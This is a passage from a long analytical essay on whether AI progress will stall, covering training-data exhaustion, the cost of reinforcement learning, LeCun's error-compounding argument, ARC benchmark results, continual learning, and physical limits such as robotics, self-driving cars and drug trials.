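The data shortage that Bloomberg reported had a longer history. At NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in December 2024, Sutskever said that pre-training as the field knew it would end. Computing power was still growing, he said, but there was only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had been trying to estimate when that text would run out.

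| | 2022 estimate | 2024 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | High-quality text | All usable public human text |
| Size of the stock | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
| Repeated use of a text | Not counted | Counted |
| Median date of exhaustion | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2032 |

The first estimate comes from Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, and the second from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*. The second started with about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, each with some 7,000 bytes of plain text, at about four bytes to a token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this gave a median of 510 trillion tokens. The researchers judged that between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, was good enough for training, and that repeated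 passes through the same text could be worth up to five times as much fresh text. These adjustments brought the stock to around 300 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that pace, a thirtyfold increase takes just under four years and would be reached in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection based on the growth of computing power. The date comes sooner if developers "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than is optimal for its training budget so that it is cheaper to run. Mild overtraining moves the date to 2027, and extreme overtraining to 2025.

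The median moved four years later between two papers published nineteen months apart. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than curated collections of books and papers, which made the estimated stock of usable text five times as large. They had also found that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the stock by another two to five. The size of the stock still depends heavily on what counts as good text. Bengio and colleagues put high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens, close to the 2022 figure, and say that training sets are already approaching that limit.

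Epoch's researchers never forecast that AI progress would stop on these dates. In 2022 they called their own assumptions unrealistic and, after polling some of their team, gave a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040. The 2024 paper concludes that developers will probably overcome the bottleneck. This conclusion was easy to miss in the news. The headline of PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* (2024) used the earliest year in the range, 2026.

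### Three premises behind the data wall

Someone who argues that AI progress will stop when human text runs out assumes that a text is useful only once, that models will always need as much text to learn as they do now, and that human text is the only useful data.

The first premise is false, but repeating data does not delay the limit by much. If repetition makes the stock of data as useful as one five times larger, and demand grows 2.4-fold a year, the delay is less than two years.

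Learning efficiency has also improved. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Some of that gain comes from learning more from the same text, but nobody knows how much. Developers can also build larger models without adding text, which could deliver the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off.

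Other sources of human data are of limited use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there are too few images and videos to prevent a shortage. Private messages and social media posts would postpone it by about a year and a half, but using them would gravely violate people's privacy. Companies could pay people to write new text, but ten million people typing all day would produce only about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

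Text written by models was much more promising. In 2024 OpenAI's systems were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on such text can lose the variety of human writing and accumulate errors from one generation to the next, an effect called model collapse. The remedy is to discard the bad output, which is easiest when a computer can check its quality.

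### Learning from checkable tasks and reasoning for longer

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether a model's answer is correct. A developer has the model attempt a math problem with a known answer, or a programming task with a set of tests, many times, and a checker marks each attempt. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Because the model writes its own training material, the developer needs problems and checkers instead of trillions of words of human text. Bengio and colleagues say that developers trained the recent reasoning models on millions of these self-generated chains of reasoning.

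This training also makes it worthwhile to let a model reason for longer when someone is using it. The model can split a problem into steps, try a second approach or check its work. Sinha and colleagues found that ordinary models became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that making the models larger did not help. Reasoning models did not have this problem.

Both methods require a lot of compute. During pre-training, a model gets a small correction for every token of human text, or 10,000 corrections for 10,000 tokens. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether its final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises Ord's view that reinforcement learning is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less efficient than pre-training and that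 its gains generalise less.

Improving results through longer reasoning also takes steeply increasing amounts of computing power. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy on a hard mathematics test rising in a roughly straight line as computing power multiplies, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much as the last. In an extreme case, Ord calculated that an early version of o3 made 1,024 attempts at each visual puzzle in a set, writing about 43 million words and costing about $30,000 per puzzle. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve one in about four minutes, and a person hired online would have charged less than $5.

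That price was not typical for long. Ord was more impressed by o3-mini, which used a thousandth of the computing power and did better than the earlier trend suggested. The high cost of first demonstrating an ability can be a poor guide to what it will cost a year later.

### Why progress might still slow

The best current argument for a slowdown is that these methods worked, but part of their success cannot be repeated. Suppose a company devotes 1% of its training computation to reinforcement learning. It can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, by raising the share to 50%. After that, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

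Ord estimates that raising a model's score on a reasoning test from 20% to 80% often takes about 100 times as much computation at run time. He also finds that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings about the same gain as a threefold increase in reasoning at run time. The same rise in score would then take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If computing power grows fourfold a year, an increase that large would take more than six and a half years. If better algorithms raise the effective growth to twelvefold a year, it would take less than four.

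Such growth also depends on continued funding. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If investors pulled back and computing power stopped growing while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective computing power would still grow, but at only about 44% of its former rate, measured in orders of magnitude. Progress might slow further, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms.

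By November 2026, no such slowdown had appeared on METR's software tasks. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about twice as fast as it had from 2019 to 2025. This does not refute the argument, because the one-off gain from reinforcement learning may not be exhausted yet. But people who still make the argument have to explain why the slowdown is about to begin, more than two years after o1.

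The need for checkable answers may prove a more lasting limit. Bengio and colleagues warn that synthetic data could cause model collapse in creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses. Researchers are trying to train separate models to judge such work, but this approach was still largely theoretical in early 2026. One difficulty is that a model trained with a poor judge would learn poor judgement, and METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

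How much this limits progress depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Sarma and colleagues propose looking at models that cost $10 billion or more to train. If these models do well on unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks, the case for a slowdown becomes much weaker. If they improve on the usual tests but remain unreliable elsewhere, then more computing power and more checkable problems are probably not enough.

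## Arguments that a missing ability blocks transformative AI

Some critics accept that more computing power will keep raising AI models' scores on the usual tests, and still expect no transformation soon. They think language models lack an ability that more computing power will never supply. Over the years they have named common sense, planning, novel reasoning, reliability over long tasks and learning on the job. Call the ability X. Like any blocker, the lack of X depends on four premises:

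1. Necessity: AI cannot transform the economy without X.
2. Deficit: today's systems lack X.
3. Method: today's ways of building AI cannot produce X.
4. Replacement: nobody will find another way before the date in question.

Critics mostly offer evidence of the deficit, which is the easiest premise to prove. A critic gives a model a task that a ten-year-old can do and publishes the failure, and often nobody disputes the result. But a failure in 2024 shows only what one model could not do then, while the conclusion is about the 2030s or 2040s. Someone who is certain of the deficit but only 75% sure of each of the other three premises should multiply those probabilities and put the conclusion at 42%.

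### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has put the argument into a formula. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

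P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, concluded that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. If e is 1% and an answer takes 1,000 steps,

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004%

The algebra in the error-compounding argument is right, so any weakness must lie in the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent of one another, and errors are never corrected.

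LeCun has been open about the assumption of independence. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls it "a very strong assumption", and PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that he wrote it into his slides for a seminar in September 2025. The formula's hidden premise is that errors are permanent, and this matters far more. If a model, or a program that checks its work, catches and corrects 99% of the errors, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and

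0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90, or 90%

| Errors caught and repaired | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

The right-hand column partly supports LeCun's argument. Catching 99% of errors lets a system complete tasks a hundred times as long, but its chance of success still falls exponentially as tasks get longer. To avoid that decline, a system has to check more carefully on longer tasks or be able to go back and fix old mistakes.

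Miranda describes the second possibility as a process with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 1% at each step and, once off track, finds its way back with probability 10%. In the long run it is on track

0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10) = 91%

of the time, however long the task. This is roughly how people write. A first draft full of mistakes does not prevent a correct final version, because only the final version counts. Miranda proposes measuring which of the two curves real systems follow when they work with a checker, but reports no results yet.

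It is also doubtful that every token is a chance to fail. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If only those tokens can ruin an answer, a 1,000-token answer has about 90 chances to fail, and with a 1% risk at each, it succeeds about 40% of the time. The researchers have not fitted their model to measured success rates, so their argument gives reason to doubt LeCun's curve but does not replace it.

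The argument still holds in a narrower form. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proposes that earlier errors do lasting harm only once a model has committed to a meaning from which it can no longer reach the right answer. An AI agent that emails the wrong customer or deletes the wrong database is in a similar position. Larger models make fewer mistakes per step, according to *LEAD* (2026), but the remaining mistakes still compound, so size alone does not solve the problem. LeCun's formula is therefore a fair warning about work in which mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo. This includes a good deal of paid work, but far from every long answer.

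### Apple's puzzles and a million moves without an error

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, appeared to provide experimental support for the formula. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), the models did well up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

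Critics replied within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that the longest solutions did not fit within the models' output limits. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the models lost marks for not solving them. Models that could not list every move of a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle could write a short program to list them.

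Sinha and colleagues raise a simpler objection. The models made many correct moves before the first wrong one, so they evidently knew the procedure and made a mistake carrying it out. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves. A player who understood it but got 1% of moves wrong, and could not take them back, would finish without an error about once in 30,000 attempts. On this view, supplying the method made no difference because the models already knew it.

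Meyerson and colleagues then showed that a weak model could avoid such slips. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning stage, and asked for one move at a time. Each request contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and threw away any response that was badly formatted or unusually long, because those were more often wrong. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the wrong one wins a race to a lead of k votes is

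1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

The model's error rate was around one in a thousand, so at k = 3 the chance of a wrong result is about one in a billion per move. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The lead it needs, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the amount of checking needed rises far more slowly than LeCun's formula would suggest.

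The method only works on a task that somebody has already divided into small steps. The model's most likely answer at each step must also be the right one, so voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so their experiment did not test whether a model can find one in an unfamiliar situation.

### Chollet's tests of novel reasoning

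François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built a test for that ability in 2019. Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorised answers help little. People find the tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

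The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since added two versions. ARC-AGI-2 requires more steps of reasoning and takes a person about five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds for the original. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) |
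|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% | | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | |
| March 2026 | Best models | | | Below 1% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

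AI systems took five years to do well on the original test and less than six months to do well on the games. The scores up to 2024 come from a statement by Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, and the scores for GPT-5.2 Pro come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The March figure is from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the games, and the later figures are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

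Chollet was right about pre-training alone. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models with only pre-training were still doing badly on the original test in March 2026, and Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, described pre-training as having reached a plateau on true generalisation. But companies could add other methods to pre-training. OpenAI trained o3 in long reasoning, which raised the score from 5% to 75.7% in one year, or to 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. This happened without anybody abandoning language models, so the premise that they had to be replaced was wrong. Chollet wrote at the time that everyone would have to revise their intuitions about AI.

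The foundation suspects that, for the first two versions of its test, models trained on so many similar puzzles that nothing in the test was new to them, rather than learning to handle novelty. Because a computer can check the solutions, a developer can train a model on millions of invented grid puzzles. While solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by the numbers that ARC's files use for them, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the numbering. For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation therefore built private games unlike the public ones, and scored players on how few actions they needed compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time.

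GPT-6 Astra's result on these games is hard to explain as memorization. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. The result depends on the test conditions. The model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between moves. The Decoder reported during an earlier dispute over settings that Chollet considers such features fair if every customer can use them and nobody built them for the test.

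It's less clear what the scores imply for the economy. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as demanding what real-world tasks demand, namely handling novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting, which is the necessity premise. After GPT-6 succeeded, the foundation stressed how much the games leave out, since they follow fixed rules and have a definite end. The two statements are compatible because an ability can be necessary for transformative AI without being sufficient, and the foundation had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived. But the score of under 1% in March gave no indication of how long the deficit would last, and a forecast of slow progress depends on that.

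### Learning on the job

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training, like a new employee's in the first six months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focused on it in an influential essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), after spending over a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his show. The models were often good at a task on the first attempt, but they never got better at it. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never touched the instrument. He argued that no instructions could be good enough to make this work.

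Patel's argument that the missing ability is necessary is better than most. He thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they pick up context, notice their own failures and make small improvements, and less because of raw intellect. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up missing receipts, and that by 2032 one could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. He expected the second to change the economy very quickly, because copies of one model could pool what each had learned. So his forecast of slow progress depends on how long it takes to find a way for AI to learn on the job, which he could only estimate by judgement.

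AI companies had been calling 2025 the year of agents. On Patel's podcast that October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it would instead be the decade of agents, because agents could not remember what people told them, used computers poorly and were not yet intelligent enough. He considered these problems solvable but difficult, and based his estimate of a decade on his experience in the field.

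Their later statements moved in different directions. Patel wrote in December 2025 that companies would probably announce some form of continual learning within a year, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten. Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. That was a large change within three months of the podcast, but it concerned how useful agents had become, and an agent can be very useful without remembering anything from the day before.

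Developers have mostly worked around the deficit by giving models more to read: longer records of earlier work, notes that a model writes for itself and summaries of old conversations. GPT-6's results on ARC-AGI-3 under two sets of conditions test this approach. The model did much worse when it played from its own notes, like Patel's saxophone pupils, than when its reasoning was preserved. So Patel was right that written instructions lose something. Yet OpenAI recovered nearly all of the loss by keeping and condensing more of the record, without permanently changing the model. This doesn't show whether the same method works for a job, because each ARC-AGI-3 game was meant to take people no more than about 20 minutes, while an accountant builds up knowledge of a client over years.

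### The proofs of November 2026

LeCun's Harvard slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models are not good for.

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days after the release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers with formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computer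 can calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs establish that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP result the year's most important in complexity theory so far.

These proofs refute the claims that systems built on language models cannot produce deep new reasoning and that they cannot hold a very long argument together. Under LeCun's formula, even one unrepaired error per million lines would give a proof of 17 million lines about a one in 24 million chance of being correct. The proof exists because Lean rejects faulty steps and a model can try again. The formula applies only to pure next-token predictors, and a model with a checker is no longer one. But companies can build and sell that combination, so the formula doesn't support a forecast of slow AI progress.

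Chollet's account of the limits fits the proofs better. *ARC-AGI-3*, published seven months earlier, said that for reasoning models to automate a field, the underlying model must know the field well and there must be exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions more fully than almost any other subject. The paper also said that machines that could produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach, and whether these proofs count as such innovation depends partly on how the term is defined. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, although he says Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

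### Where models still fall short

Three days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

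The study set a high bar, research that Epoch's staff would be happy to publish, and the better model's average of 82% hardly suggests that it is useless. Two Claude models did match a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. But the models rated their own output above human work that was better, which supports the surviving version of LeCun's argument. A system that cannot recognise better work needs a person or a program like Lean to catch its mistakes, so it belongs nearer the top row of the table of repair rates than the bottom. In another experiment, agents given six days and $3,000 each to produce a scientific paper had the same trouble. R&D World, a trade magazine, reports that they reviewed literature and ran experiments competently but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers received scores of reject or strong reject.

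Google researchers found that the best AI models are less reliable on easy questions than their single-try scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the models' 14% failure rate doesn't predict how often they would fail at office work. Still, an employer who wants to stop checking an AI's work needs it to be right consistently, and ordinary benchmarks report single-try accuracy instead.

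### When one deficit gives way to another

Defenders of the missing-ability argument can reasonably reply to all this progress that if transformative AI needs ten abilities, models with only nine still fall short. LeCun's own list of missing abilities has changed as models have acquired some of them. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted in mid-2026 that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them useless for signals such as video from industrial sensors. He still dismisses the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026), and his new company has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn from images, sound and other sensory data instead.

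The reply has some force, because people who announce AI's successes also tend to choose the tasks on which it succeeds. That can be misleading. In Epoch's results, two models with about the same benchmark scores were 17 points apart on real work. The failures may also have a single cause. LeCun told Fridman that developers can train a model to answer the 80% of questions people usually ask, but that a vast number of unusual ones will always remain. On this view, each success extends what a model can handle without removing the cause of its failures.

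But the reply also replaces a specific claim that evidence can refute, such as "AI lacks novel reasoning", with the vaguer claim that AI lacks some ability or other. The vaguer claim is almost certainly true today, and would probably remain true of a system that did most of the world's work. People who design tests look for things models cannot do, and *ARC-AGI-3* defines the gap it measures as a moving target, so there will be a test with a low score for as long as any gap exists. A low score shows that there is a gap, but not how large it is, how fast it is closing or whether it must close before AI can transform the economy. A critic who relies on an unnamed deficit therefore needs a new argument that whatever is missing is necessary for transformative AI and will stay missing.

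Some deficits have lasted much longer than others. AI systems beat each successive version of ARC faster than the last, though companies could see the format and had a strong incentive to train for it. Reliable vision and good research judgement have also attracted plenty of effort, but both are still weak. A critic who predicted in 2024 that AI would continue to lack good judgement would have been much more accurate so far than one who predicted the same about mathematics.

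### What would make the claim testable

A claim about a missing ability is testable when it specifies a task, a date and a mechanism. The task defines what counts as having the ability. Without a date, a critic can be right merely by waiting, and others can declare the claim refuted too early. The mechanism explains why present methods should fail, so observers can check whether a system failed for the predicted reason.

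By this standard LeCun's formula has a mechanism but no task or date. Both could be added, since an error rate and a repair rate are enough to calculate what length of task should defeat a given system. Miranda's comparison of curves would then test the mechanism directly. ARC supplied very clear tasks. Patel came closest to providing all three, with a small firm's taxes as the task, 2028 as the date and models' inability to build up experience as the mechanism. A sharper version might be that through 2028 no AI system will keep a firm's books for six months and make fewer mistakes in the last month than in the first. If a system manages it, either models have become able to build up experience or bookkeeping never required that ability. If systems fail because they misread scanned receipts, the forecast will be correct, but the result won't support Patel's explanation.

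Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues propose revising the assumptions behind long timelines when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete is now about a working week. If it keeps doubling at its recent pace, it will reach three weeks, at a 50% success rate, around May 2027.

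## Robots, laboratories, chips and power: limits set by the physical world

A sceptic can expect slow change without claiming that AI lacks any ability, because physical processes do not speed up just because a machine thinks quickly. Someone must still build the robots, follow the patients in a drug trial and connect the data centre to the grid.

Even people who expect fast AI progress accept some physical limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the inherent complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. He still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, because he thought intelligence would eventually find ways around many of these limits. A forecast based on physical delays therefore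 depends on how much of each delay comes from physical processes, such as cell division, and how much comes from money, habit or rules that a parliament could change, such as licensing requirements.

### Robots and the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argued in September 2025 that no amount of investment would make today's humanoid robots good with their hands. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train their humanoids largely on video of people at work, and he thinks video leaves out the most important information, which is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a Swedish laboratory, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times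 as long, though she could see the match and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

Learning from huge amounts of data has worked for speech, images and text. Brooks points out that people had long been able to record and transmit all three, so engineers knew which parts of the signal mattered. There is no such technology for touch, so there is no large store of touch data to learn from. He concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) added that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic" beside human hands beyond 2036. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money, but he has published and marked his predictions every year since 2018.

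The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that any task can be automated by paying enough people to record themselves doing it and training on the recordings. Brooks disputes that such training would be enough, since a recording without touch may lack what the robot needs. But he admits that language models surprised him. Researchers had wrongly expected that a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to. One reader of his essay asked whether video might similarly be enough for robots to learn manual skills.

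Some 2026 results suggest that it might be enough for many jobs. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 turns camera images and instructions into movements. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets from loose bins and sorted them into the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked. If one bracket in 25 went wrong and the robot handled one a minute, a person would have to step in about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

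General-purpose language models improved even faster. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and got a good painting of the bridge after five rounds. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in 143 valid attempts.

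The failures are roughly where Brooks would expect them. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, after five practice rounds at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes and was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. A DeepMind model from July showed a similar divide within one job. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, it unscrewed a light bulb with a five-fingered hand in 92% of attempts but screwed one in in only 36%, a task in which people find the start of the thread mostly by feel.

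It is hard to judge from such a short record how long these failures will last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the odds that the best system outscores a leading robot model from October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Playground sells robot evaluations, and most of the recent rise came from two models released within eight days, so the new trend may not hold. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the top model fully finished one attempt in ten, which works out to about 30 minutes and $115 per success. Most of that time and money went to failed attempts. Each attempt took about three minutes and cost about $11.50, so a model that succeeded nine times in ten would cost about $13 per success without being any faster or cheaper to run.

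The lack of touch data is an engineering problem that few people have seriously tried to solve. The danger from falling robots is closer to a physical limit. A robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, and because it also falls from twice the height, it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Factories can deal with this danger by fencing robots off, as they have done for decades, or by giving them wheels. Brooks himself expects that within fifteen years there will be plenty of robots with wheels, grippers and extra arms, and that people will still call them humanoids. His argument is strong against machines that can step into any human job without changes to the work, but a sceptic who uses it to predict slow economic change must also assume that firms will not rearrange the work to suit the machines.

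### Thirty-nine years of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the usual example of how slowly AI moves into the physical world. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in Google's prototype in 2012. In August 2026 he took a robotaxi from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, and it left him somewhere other than his house despite 20 minutes with customer support. Waymo, the clear leader in the American market, is now licensed to operate up to about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's total.

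For much of that time the obstacle was software, since computers could not reliably recognise what was in an image until the 2010s. After that came the problem of proving that the cars were safe, which really does take time on the road. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, it must drive N miles without a death, where

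(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8)^N = 0.05, so N ≈ 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. By the same calculation, 4,000 cars would need less than four months, or less than a year if each car spent only a third of its time on the road.

The miles have to be driven in the physical world, but most of the wait has other causes. A company can drive them in parallel if it has the money for the cars and permission to run them. But regulators allow a large fleet only after a small one has driven safely, so the early years are slow however much the company spends. A major change to the software also makes some of the earlier miles less relevant.

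Self-driving cars also still depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent remote staff so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business makes money. Public resistance is another obstacle. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite resistance to self-driving cars, even though they are safer than human drivers, as a case where protecting the status quo holds back progress. Their choice of example is notable because they generally expect institutions to set a slow pace for AI.

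A forecaster who applies the history of cars to other machines assumes that each new physical job will need its own decades of development. That was reasonable when engineers built perception and planning separately for every product, but it is less reasonable if one model can carry skills from job to job. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the on-robot version of its July model can adapt to an entirely new body with a few hours of data. Proving a robot safe takes much longer than adapting it, though, and a robot that lifts elderly patients would need both.

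### Why drug trials take years

Before a new drug goes on sale, its developer tests it on people in three phases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guide *Step 3: Clinical Research*, gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Main question | Volunteers | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
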